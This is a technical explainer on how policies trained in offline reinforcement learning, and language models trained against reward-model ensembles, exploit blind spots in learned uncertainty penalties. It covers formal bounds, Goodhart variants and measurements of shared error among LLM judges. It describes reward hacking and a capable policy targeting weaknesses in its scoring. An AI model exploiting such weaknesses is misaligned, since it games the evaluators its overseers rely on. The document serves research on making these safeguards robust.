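# How optimized policies exploit errors in learned uncertainty penalties

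## What an uncertainty penalty is and how a policy is trained against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Often the agent cannot practise in the real world, because trial and error could harm patients or break a robot. It then has to learn from estimates, which may include a model of how the world responds, a prediction of future reward or, for a chatbot, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. These estimates tend to be accurate for inputs similar to their training data and can be badly wrong elsewhere. A common safeguard is an uncertainty penalty, another learned score that rates how unfamiliar or doubtful each input is. The training procedure subtracts this score from the reward, which encourages the agent to stay where the estimates are accurate.

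The uncertainty score is learned from the same limited data as the estimates, and it also has errors. Training searches for actions with a high penalized reward, and an action can get one because the estimates overrate it and its uncertainty score is too low. Experiments are needed to determine how often training finds such actions and how often agents fail for other reasons.

### Rewards, values and the Bellman backup

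At each step, the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. A good policy earns a high discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

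Most of the methods discussed here learn Q from the fact that an action's value is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Given a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), training moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This step is called a Bellman backup, and learning this way is called bootstrapping because the target contains another value estimate. When actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the maximum can't be computed directly, so a policy network proposes a′ and a separate training step pushes that network towards actions with high Q.

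Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.9. Walking forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The robot takes a step in state s, earns 1 and arrives in s′, where Q's estimate for walking on is 10. The target for this step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which matches its true value.

### Why a policy drifts away from its data

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. Suppose the robot's dataset contains no leap from s′. A leap would leave the robot lying on its back, where it earns nothing, so its true value is 0. But the Q network outputs a value for every action, recorded or not, and its output for the leap happens to be 30. This is now the maximum Q-value at s′, so the target for the ordinary step before it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. The same error makes the target one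 state earlier 26.2, and it continues to spread to earlier states. No backup ever corrects the 30, because no recorded transition begins with a leap.

Even if a network's errors over many unrecorded actions are random and not too high on average, taking the maximum selects an action whose value is overestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, explains that if a policy can produce out-of-distribution actions (actions unlike those in the training data) to which Q assigns excessive values, it will learn to do so. An agent that can still act in the world corrects these errors by trying the overvalued actions and recording the results, but an offline agent cannot. The tutorial reproduces an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the policy's real return rose and then collapsed during training. Enlarging the dataset did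 not generally prevent the collapse, which suggests a cause other than ordinary overfitting.

### Where to subtract the penalty

The generic remedy replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is the learned uncertainty score and the weight λ sets how much reward the agent must expect before it accepts a given amount of doubt. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, presents this formula for model-based methods. These first fit a model of the environment's dynamics to the dataset and then let the policy act inside the model. MOPO, an algorithm of 2020 whose guarantee requires u to bound the model's error, is a well-known example. The formula makes sense there because the policy's own choices, unfamiliar ones included, appear in the synthetic transitions as (s, a) and incur the penalty. Ensemble-based penalties of this kind are still the usual practice according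 to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), which adds that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make performance worse.

Without a dynamics model the formula does almost nothing. The reason appears in Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. Their starting point was the exploration bonus, a score b(s, a) that is small for familiar state-action pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. Agents that can gather new data add it to the reward in order to seek out what they do not know. An offline agent should do the reverse and subtract it, hence "anti-exploration". But every pair (s, a) in an offline backup comes from the dataset, and on the dataset b is close to zero by design. In the robot's case the target would be 1 − 0 + 0.9 × 30, which is still 28. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore moved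 the penalty to where the unrecorded action enters, inside the value target:

r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)).

If b is 25 for the leap and 0 for walking, the leap now counts for 5 and walking for 10. The maximum picks walking, and the target returns to 10. (The letter b here already includes the weight λ.)

Subtracting the penalty b from the reward is equivalent to subtracting it from the next value if every state and action can be updated exactly. With the penalty on the reward, the update is Q ← r − b + γQ, where the Q on the right belongs to the next state and action. Substituting Q′ = Q + b gives Q′ ← r + γ(Q′ − b), with a policy that picks the action with the highest Q′ − b. Either way, the policy maximizes the discounted sum of r − b. Offline training updates only the recorded state-action pairs, so the equivalence fails and the second form is the useful one. *Anti-Exploration by Random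 Network Distillation* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) uses the second form for the same reason.

An uncertainty score must be more reliable when it is subtracted as a penalty than when it is added as an exploration bonus. Levine and colleagues point out that exploration works as long as the options it favours include some good behaviour, even alongside plenty of bad behaviour. An agent that can collect more data wastes only a trial when its score is misleading. An offline agent can't, so it needs a score that measures how far to trust each value estimate, which Levine and colleagues call "a much higher bar".

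### Three families of score

All the common scores are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from randomness in the world, but they estimate it in quite different ways.

Ensemble disagreement is the spread, such as the standard deviation, of the predictions of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Near the training data, the predictions are similar because the data constrain all the networks, but far from the data they can differ. Ensembles can require a lot of computation. One of the ensemble methods that Nikulin and colleagues compare may need up to 500 value networks.

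Random network distillation (RND) trains a network f to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network g on the training data. The score is the remaining error, ‖f(s, a) − g(s, a)‖². *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND as an exploration bonus for video games.

Distance and density scores work on a network's features, the internal vector into which it turns an input. A distance score is high when this vector is far from those of the training examples, and a density score is high when few of them are nearby. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) justifies this by noting that a distant point is no longer distant once it is added to the training set, so the score falls with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should. One method in the software library *probly* (2026) turns the density into a pseudo-count of how many training examples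 of a class the input resembles. These methods all rely on the network giving unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar features, which it fails to do under feature collapse.

### The same set-up in language models

For a language model, the state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the language model on the scores. As a safeguard, they may use several reward models and subtract a multiple of the models' disagreement from their average score, which again gives r − λu. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) lists such penalties among the known defences, along with plain averaging and taking the worst score.

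Best-of-N involves no Bellman backup, so errors cannot compound from one state to the next. They can still affect which response is selected, and a larger N makes that selection stronger. Suppose one response in 200 is bad but beats every ordinary response on the penalized score. A single draw produces such a response 0.5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one is sampled, and therefore selected, is about 8 per cent with N = 16 and about 72 per cent with N = 256.

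### Blind spots, and three ways to fail

A blind spot is an input on which the penalty is low even though the reward, model or value estimate is badly wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), for example, a panel of four language models from different families gave a unanimous wrong answer on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test. Two of the six were grading artifacts. In the other four, the models shared a mistaken convention or assumption, and a penalty based on disagreement over the answer would have been zero on all four. The same panel had no unanimous errors on 530 mathematics problems, so how often blind spots occur depends a good deal on the subject.

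A policy can do badly under a penalty for at least three reasons, only one of which is that it found a blind spot in a faulty score. The robot's leap (estimated value 30, true value 0, against 10 for walking) can illustrate each of them.

The penalty may be small even where the error is large. Suppose the uncertainty score for the leap is 0.5. The leap still counts for 29.5 with λ = 1 and 25 with λ = 10, so raising λ barely helps. The agent needs a more accurate score. Shared error in an ensemble and feature collapse both make the score too low. So does misspecification, where no setting of the network's weights can represent the true values. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of formal guarantees, notes that pessimism doesn't protect against misspecification, because the bias does not show up as uncertainty where data are plentiful.

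The penalty can also reflect the error but be too small to offset the reward. Suppose the score for the leap is 15, far above that of any other action. The score correctly flags the leap, but with λ = 1 the leap still has a penalized value of 15 and beats walking. Here a larger weight does help, and anything above 1.34 is enough, but it can make the policy too cautious. Suppose the dataset also contains a little jogging, with a correct value of 14 and a score of 4. Jogging beats walking only while λ stays below 1, so no single weight both rejects the leap and keeps the jog. Nikulin and colleagues describe their own coefficient as controlling the level of conservatism, and its useful range has to be found by tuning.

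The remaining possibility is that the penalty measures the wrong quantity. Many penalties measure uncertainty about the dynamics, meaning where the robot will be after an action. If the model predicts perfectly that a leap puts the robot on its back, the penalty is correctly zero. But if training never includes an action from that position, the value estimate for lying there is arbitrary, and an estimate of 33 is enough to make the leap look worth 30. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) produced this situation deliberately by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true one, which makes every penalty for model error zero. The policies failed on most of the test environments while their value estimates exploded. The leap is a blind spot in this case too, since its penalty is low and its value is wrong, but a more accurate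 penalty of the same kind would not help because the existing one already measures the model's error correctly.

A poor return can result from any of these cases, so telling them apart requires checking the penalty on the inputs the policy chose. If the penalty is high there, the reward outweighed it. If it is low, either the score misestimates the quantity it is meant to measure, or it estimates that quantity accurately but the quantity doesn't matter.

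### Kinds of evidence

Afrin and Shihab prove, under stated assumptions, that a panel of judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, however large the panel is. The proof does not establish how large such errors are in real reward models.

An uncertainty score can be tested without a policy. The researcher computes the score on inputs where the right answer is known and checks whether it is high where it should be. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) does this on a toy dataset, where a method built on a plain feature network stays certain even far from the training data. *Wrong Together* (2026) does it for language models that simulate users. Disagreement among the simulators separated invalid from valid estimates with an AUC of 0.71 for absolute levels and 0.87 for contrasts between estimates (0.5 is chance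 and 1 is perfect), although 58 per cent of the variance in their errors was shared by all the simulators. These tests are limited because the researcher picks the inputs, whereas a policy searches for its own. A score can also pass such a test and still work poorly as a training penalty. Nikulin and colleagues found that RND flagged unfamiliar actions about as well as a 25-network ensemble, yet policies trained against a naive version of RND did poorly.

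Experiments with trained policies address the question most directly because they include the search. But the return combines every cause of failure unless the design separates them, as the swap to the true dynamics model does. Trials of remedies add a further check, since a fix aimed at one cause should work only if that cause was present. This inference is less reliable than it looks, because a remedy can work for reasons its inventors did not intend. Sims and colleagues argue that this happened with the standard penalties for model error, and that those penalties worked mainly by holding down the values of states that training never updated.

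## Formal arguments: why optimization selects the penalty's errors

The robot's leap is a single action with a single wrong value, but the same analysis applies to a whole policy. It leads to theorems that guarantee good behaviour as long as the uncertainty score is large enough everywhere. These theorems also make it easy to see what happens when the score is too small in a few places.

### The gap between the estimate and the truth

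Take the model-based setting, where a policy π trains inside a learned model of the environment. Let J(π) be the discounted return that π really gets and M(π) the return it gets inside the model. With a known reward function, the two can differ only because the model predicts some next states wrongly. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, the paper behind the algorithm of that name, make this exact with a lemma adapted from earlier work. Imagine running π in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. With j = 0 the return is J(π), and as j grows it approaches M(π). Moving the switch one step later changes only one transition, so the total difference is a sum of one-step errors:

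M(π) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ e(sₜ, aₜ)].

e(s, a) is γ times the amount by which the true value of the model's predicted next state exceeds the true value of the actual next state. It is positive where the model is too optimistic. The expectation is over the states that π visits inside the model.

The penalized estimate P(π) is the model return minus λ times the discounted sum of u along the same path. Subtracting J(π) gives

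P(π) − J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (e(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ))].

Call this difference the gap of π. Each visited state adds its estimation error minus its penalty.

Training searches for the policy with the highest P(π), which is the real return plus the gap. Nothing in P(π) separates the two parts, so a unit of gap counts for exactly as much as a unit of real return. Suppose training settles on a policy π̂ although some other policy π is really better. Since P(π̂) is at least P(π), it follows that

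J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ gap(π̂) − gap(π).

A worse policy can therefore be selected only if its gap exceeds the better policy's by at least the difference in their returns. A gap that was the same for every policy, however large, would do no harm because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot's leap carries it onto flat ground, where it would jog for a return of 14, but the robot actually lands on its back and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the error e is 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, so the leap looks worth 12.6, compared with 10 for walking. Any penalty above 2.6 makes walking score higher. The theorems require a penalty of at least 12.6, which brings the leap's estimated value down to its true value or below.

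### MOPO's guarantee

If λu is at least |e| at every state and action, no term in the sum is positive, so P(π) is a lower bound on the real return of every policy. Maximizing P(π) is therefore safe, because the real return cannot be lower than P(π).

How large does the penalty have to be? If each reward lies between 0 and r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). The error at one step is then at most γr_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and the real next state, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Yu and colleagues call u an "admissible error estimator" if it is an upper bound on the model's error, measured by a distance such as this one, for all states and actions. They set λ to the matching factor, here γr_max/(1 − γ). Their theorem says that the policy π̂ with the highest penalized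 estimate satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π),

where U(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. If the dataset covers some good policy well, U is small for that policy, and π̂ must be nearly as good.

The proof is one line:

J(π̂) ≥ P(π̂) ≥ P(π) = M(π) − λU(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The second inequality holds because π̂ is the maximizer, and the equality is the definition of P. The last inequality holds because the model can underestimate π's value by at most λU(π). The factor of 2 appears because the penalty subtracts λU(π) and the model's error can subtract up to λU(π) more.

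The first inequality is the reason u must bound the error for every state and action. It compares the penalized estimate of π̂ with its real return, so the bound has to hold on the states that π̂ visits. Those states aren't known until training is over, so the only way to be sure of the bound in advance is to assume it everywhere. The last inequality requires much less, because π can be the policy that collected the data, and on the states that policy visits, the model is accurate and a good u is easy to get.

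MOPO as implemented does not satisfy this assumption. Its u is the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state, and Yu and colleagues say that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also tune λ. The theoretical value would be hard to use. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) cites a maximum reward of at least about 11.7 per step for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, which makes λ about 1,158 at the usual γ = 0.99. A total variation error of 0.01 would then subtract 11.6 from the reward, about the maximum for a step, and the trained policy would avoid almost anything unfamiliar. A smaller λ permits more, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

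### The matching condition for penalties on values

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a similar theorem for a penalty inside the value target. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step of an H-step task. At each step it estimates the Bellman backup from the data, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) and picks the action with the highest result. Γ is a valid "uncertainty quantifier" if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the possible datasets, it is at least as large as the backup's error at all states, actions and steps at once. The learned policy then falls short of the best policy by at most twice the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path. This bound has the same form as MOPO's, and Akgül and colleagues treat MOPO as one variant of the method.

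A valid uncertainty quantifier needs bounds that all hold at once with high probability. Bounds that are each valid on their own do not guarantee this. If a score gives each of 10,000 state-action pairs its own 95 per cent confidence bound, about 500 of the bounds fail on average, and the optimizer may choose a pair whose bound has failed.

Jin and colleagues also identify the source of the harm that the penalty prevents. They split the learned policy's shortfall into the overestimation along its own path and the underestimation along the best policy's path. (A third term, for imperfect optimization, is never positive if the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.) These paths run through the real environment, whereas MOPO's lemma follows the policy through the model. If the estimates of the backup are unbiased, the underestimation averages zero because the best policy does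 not depend on the dataset. The overestimation would also average zero if the learned policy were independent of the errors. But the same dataset produces both the errors and the policy, so the policy comes to favour actions whose values happen to be overestimated. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation".

The problem arises even in a single decision with no later consequences. Suppose eleven actions are all truly worth 0 and each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset contains 100 trials of each of the first ten actions and only one trial of the last. The average for each of the first ten has a standard deviation of 0.1, against 1 for the last. The last action has the highest average about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, its estimate is about 0.9 too high. Subtracting two standard errors from every average lowers the last action's estimate by 2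 and the others by 0.2, so the last action has the highest result only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

The penalty does well here because it comes from exact counts and a known noise level. Jin and colleagues prove that a valid Γ also exists when the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. This Γ is large for feature combinations that are rare in the dataset. But a neural network learns its features, and Steier warns that applying such linear bounds to arbitrary network features can produce "misleading confidence".

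Theorists accept such a strict condition because pessimism relaxes what the dataset must cover. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees need a dataset that covers every candidate policy. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 review of the theory, pessimism reduces this to coverage of a single good policy. The dataset no longer has to cover the other policies, but the penalty has to be large enough on the inputs they visit.

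### When the bound fails on a small set

Suppose the bound holds except on a small set B of blind spots, where e is larger than λu. If the comparison policy π stays out of B, the MOPO proof goes through as before, apart from its first inequality. The result becomes

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) − N(π̂) × x,

where N(π̂) is the discounted number of steps that π̂ spends in B inside the model, and x is the largest excess of e over λu there. The size of B does not appear in this formula. What counts is how long π̂ stays in B, and every step there adds to the total that training maximizes. A policy that enters at once and never leaves collects the excess up to 1/(1 − γ) times, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99.

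*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repairs the proof by setting the penalty to the maximum possible value wherever the learned bound may fail. No estimate can be wrong by more than that, so the combined penalty is valid everywhere. The remaining loss in performance depends on how likely the best policy is to enter the penalized set. This works if the designer can tell where the score is unreliable, which is hard in a blind spot because the score there looks normal.

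The number of regions where the penalty misses an error matters little, as an example shows. A policy can settle in any of 10,000 regions, all with the same true value. The value estimate is exact in 9,900 of them and too high by 10 in the other 100. The penalty cancels the error in 98 of those 100 regions and is zero everywhere else, including the remaining two.

| Average overestimation | No penalty | With penalty |
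|---|---|---|
| Region chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Region with the highest estimate | 10 | 10 |

This uncertainty score is excellent by the usual measures. It is right in 9,998 of 10,000 regions, separates overvalued regions from the rest with an AUC of 0.99, and cuts the average overestimation by 98%. But an optimizer will still choose an overvalued region, and the overestimation there is as large as before. The penalty only reduces the number of regions the optimizer might choose from 100 to two.

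Since all the regions have the same true value, the policy loses no real return here, and only its forecast is wrong. If the two remaining blind spots were truly worth 0 and every other region 5, the policy would choose one of the blind spots because their estimate is 10, and it would get 0 instead of 5.

To test a penalty, a researcher therefore needs to know how large e − λu gets among the inputs whose estimates are high enough to be selected, rather than how accurate the penalty is on average.

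### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts have studied the same problem without any learned policy. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The decision maker should therefore expect to be disappointed by that amount, although no single estimate is biased. With 30 options, the figure is about 2. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that researchers have rediscovered this bias several times. No unbiased estimator of the maximum expected value exists.

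Smith and Winkler's remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that another article used the same method a year later. This method pulls every estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind, and pulls noisier estimates harder. If the assumed noise levels and typical values are right, the winning estimate is correct on average. An uncertainty penalty is a cruder correction of the same sort, since it subtracts more from less certain estimates.

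Both corrections depend on knowing how noisy each estimate is. A learned uncertainty score only estimates that noise, and the estimate has errors. The curse therefore applies to the correction as well, because the option selected from many will tend to be one whose value was overestimated and whose noise was underestimated.

### Which versions of Goodhart's law apply

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. For a policy optimized with an uncertainty penalty, the goal is the real return and the proxy is the penalized estimate of that return.

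Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, so it applies to every penalty. The effect is fairly mild. In their simple model, options with a high proxy still have a better than average true value, though lower than the proxy suggests.

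In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. One cause is a proxy fitted to a limited range of data. Another is a measure that goes wrong beyond a certain point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, an uncertainty score with a blind spot may follow the true error closely near the training data but read too low far away, where a high reading matters most. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to overcome, using Bayesian correction. Even that correction is often too hard to compute, and it is reliable only if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. The overview describes extremal Goodhart as harder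 to anticipate, because typical outputs avoid the problem and behaviour changes sharply under stronger optimization. Likewise, a random check of 300 of the 10,000 regions would miss both blind spots about 94 per cent of the time.

Causal Goodhart, where acting on the proxy breaks the proxy's link to the goal, can also affect a penalized policy, but the argument here doesn't depend on it.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that exploits the proxy for its own goals. The argument so far doesn't require such an agent, because training can push a policy into a blind spot even if the policy doesn't represent the uncertainty score. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify as adversarial a case without hostility, the "non-causal cobra effect", in which a regulator gives an agent a goal based on the metric and the agent's own optimization then causes extremal or regressional failures. Training a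 policy on r − λu fits that description well. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and uncertainty penalties support that criticism.

In the narrower case, the policy can work out how the score behaves and target its weaknesses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied language models trained against a learned reward, did not expect its models to be capable of this and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. Language models are far more capable now, so that expectation does not carry over to them.

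### What weakens the effect

Everything so far assumes a search that finds the maximum. A weaker search may never find the blind spots. Best-of-N over the 10,000 regions selects one of the two blind spots 0.3 per cent of the time with N = 16, 5 per cent with N = 256 and 86 per cent with N = 10,000. Gradient training is harder to predict because it moves uphill from wherever it starts. It may not reach a narrow blind spot surrounded by high penalties, but it could quickly reach a broad one next to familiar states.

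Large real differences between the options also reduce the expected disappointment. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recomputed it for three options at different separations between their true values. It falls from 0.85 with no separation to 0.54, 0.21 and 0.07 with separations of 1, 2 and 3, in units of the noise. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33 per cent to 73, 92 and 98 per cent. Because of a simulation error, the original article reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a separation of 1, so the curse fades more slowly than that article indicated. Noise can also bias the forecast without changing the choice. At a separation of 1, the decision maker picks the best option almost three times out of four but should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54.

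A third reply is that a penalty that is too low does no harm where the reward estimate is accurate, or too low for the input to be selected anyway. If the score's errors are unrelated to the reward estimate's errors, harmful errors in the two will coincide only by chance. But that chance grows with the number of overvalued regions. Suppose the score misses each one independently with a probability of 2 per cent. The chance that it misses at least one is 18 per cent with ten regions and 87 per cent with 100. Independence therefore gives only weak protection unless overvalued inputs are rare. It is also a strong assumption for a score and a reward estimate learned from the same data, particularly if all members of an ensemble share an error.

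El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimization also depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Optimizing too far is merely useless in what they call the weak form of the law, but it damages the goal in the strong form, which long-tailed discrepancies make more likely. For a penalized policy the discrepancy is the gap, so a penalty that removes a thousand small errors but misses the few largest leaves the dangerous errors in place.

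MOPO's experiments give some idea of how much the strict condition matters in practice. Yu and colleagues took recorded data of HalfCheetah running and changed the reward so that the robot had to jump, which forces the policy away from the data. Without a penalty, the average return was −981 and varied enormously between runs. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement raised it to 3,577, and MOPO's usual penalty, which has no guarantee, raised it to 4,017. Penalizing the model's true error, computed with the simulator, did no better, at 3,819. On a dataset for ordinary running, the usual penalty barely changed the average return (6,406 against 6,409 without it), while penalizing the true error raised it to 6,984. An imperfect uncertainty score can thus be enough, at least when search is limited, as it was here since MOPO trained its policies only in stretches of a fixed number of steps, each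 starting from a recorded state.

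## Formal arguments: errors that the penalty cannot detect

The blind spots in the example of 10,000 regions were accidental, and a slightly better score would have removed them. But no score based on disagreement can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose J reward models score a response whose true quality is q. Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and an individual part uⱼ, so model j's score is q + c + uⱼ. The ensemble's average score is q + c plus the average of the individual errors. Disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from this average. Subtracting the average removes q and c, so disagreement depends only on the individual errors.

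Assume that all errors average zero, that the shared and individual parts are independent, that each model's total error has variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and each individual part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the first alone and divides the second by J, which gives

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

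The two always add up to σ². For J = 5 and σ = 1 they come to:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble in the last row has the least reliable average and the lowest disagreement, so anyone who reads disagreement as uncertainty will trust it most. With ρ = 0.5, the shared part accounts for 0.5 of the remaining variance of 0.6. Using twenty models reduces the variance to 0.525, but adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5.

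In this simple model, a disagreement penalty does not help. If the errors are Gaussian and equally large on every response, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of the average's error, so subtracting the spread only adds noise to the choice. The penalty can help only if the size of the errors varies across inputs and the spread is larger where the errors are larger. That is often plausible, since both parts of the error may grow as data become sparser. It would explain why disagreement in *Wrong Together* still separated valid from invalid estimates even though the simulators shared most of their error. But nothing guarantees this link on any given input, and optimization favours the inputs where it fails.

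### Why the scores alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 8 and response B a score of 6. These scores may be correct. Or A may deserve a 6 and B an 8, with all five models overrating long answers like A by 2 and underrating short ones like B by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from them, including the models' disagreement, is also the same, even though A is the better response in the first case and B in the second.

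Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. If h is any function of the response that averages zero over the candidates, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged. Shared error that varies from response to response therefore cannot be identified without an outside measurement of quality (an "anchor") or an assumption about how the errors are structured.

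One such assumption appears in *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026), which concerns classifiers that output a whole distribution of predicted probabilities. Such a classifier is "epistemically calibrated" if, within each group of inputs that receive the same distribution, the real frequency of the outcome equals the distribution's mean. The variance of the predictions then equals their expected squared error, which is what a penalty needs. But the expected squared error is always the variance plus the squared error of the mean, so the condition assumes that the mean has no error within each group. Hoarau also proves that under this condition the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean gives. Finally, the condition concerns averages over a fixed population of inputs, and a policy that picks the worst inputs within a group changes that population.

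Ordinary neural networks violate the assumption even on easy problems. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble of ten networks to fit a curve with a single input. On the left of the range, the curve oscillates rapidly and the data contain almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations and made the same errors there, so the ensemble gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty and treated the misfit as noise in the data. The ensemble also missed part of the individual error, because its members differed only in their random seeds. Training on 20 fresh datasets produced more variation than the ensemble showed. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, whereas MOPO's theorem and pessimistic value iteration need an upper bound.

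Random network distillation offers no obvious escape, because in an idealized limit its score is equivalent to an ensemble's variance.

### How much a search can gain

A variance describes a typical response, whereas best-of-N selects an untypical one. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the selected response's average score can exceed its true quality. Let the search draw K candidates, and let zₖ be the average's error on candidate k. Their main assumption is that these errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a Gaussian of some variance v. For any t > 0,

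E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/t) log E[Σ exp(tzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). The selected response's error is at most the largest error among the candidates, so the same bound applies to its expected overstatement, apart from a constant offset for the prompt that does not affect which response is selected.

With the five models above and Gaussian errors, v is 0.6, and the bound is about 1.7 at K = 10 and 2.9 at K = 1,000. At K = 1,000, an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would lower the bound only to 2.6, whereas five models with no shared error would lower it to 1.7. Someone planning a large search therefore gains much more from making the models' errors less alike than from adding models.

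The √log K bound grows slowly, and Gaussian errors cause only the mild, regressional kind of Goodhart failure. If true quality is also Gaussian, with variance 1, the winner among 1,000 candidates is overrated by about 1.5 on average but is still about 2.6 better than a random draw. The theorem's assumptions exclude the more damaging cases of long-tailed errors and errors that change as the search moves. Afrin and Shihab state the second exclusion explicitly. The bound holds for a distribution of candidates declared in advance. It extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors stay centred and light-tailed given the search's full history. Repeated policy training can break that condition by moving towards regions where the scores are badly calibrated, so the bound is much better suited to best-of-N than to a trained policy.

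Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds in simulation for 120 configurations, with one to eight judges, two to 32 candidates and correlations from 0 to 0.9, using 50,000 prompts for each. No average exceeded its bound. The average largest error among the candidates reached up to 79 per cent of its bound, and the selected response's average overstatement up to 56 per cent. Because the simulated errors were Gaussian by construction, the simulation tests the algebra and the code but not whether real judges behave this way.

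### Shared error in real judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for language models that judge which of two responses is better, using pairs with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so by the variance formula they are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4. The average correlation was about the same for frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as for three Gemini models (0.40).

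Frontier and open-weight judges shared far fewer errors with each other (0.07). Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three frontier models alone was more accurate, at 93.3 per cent against 91.5, because independence helps little if the added judges are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues also warn that when a subgroup of judges fails together, the average measured correlation may fall even as majority decisions get worse.

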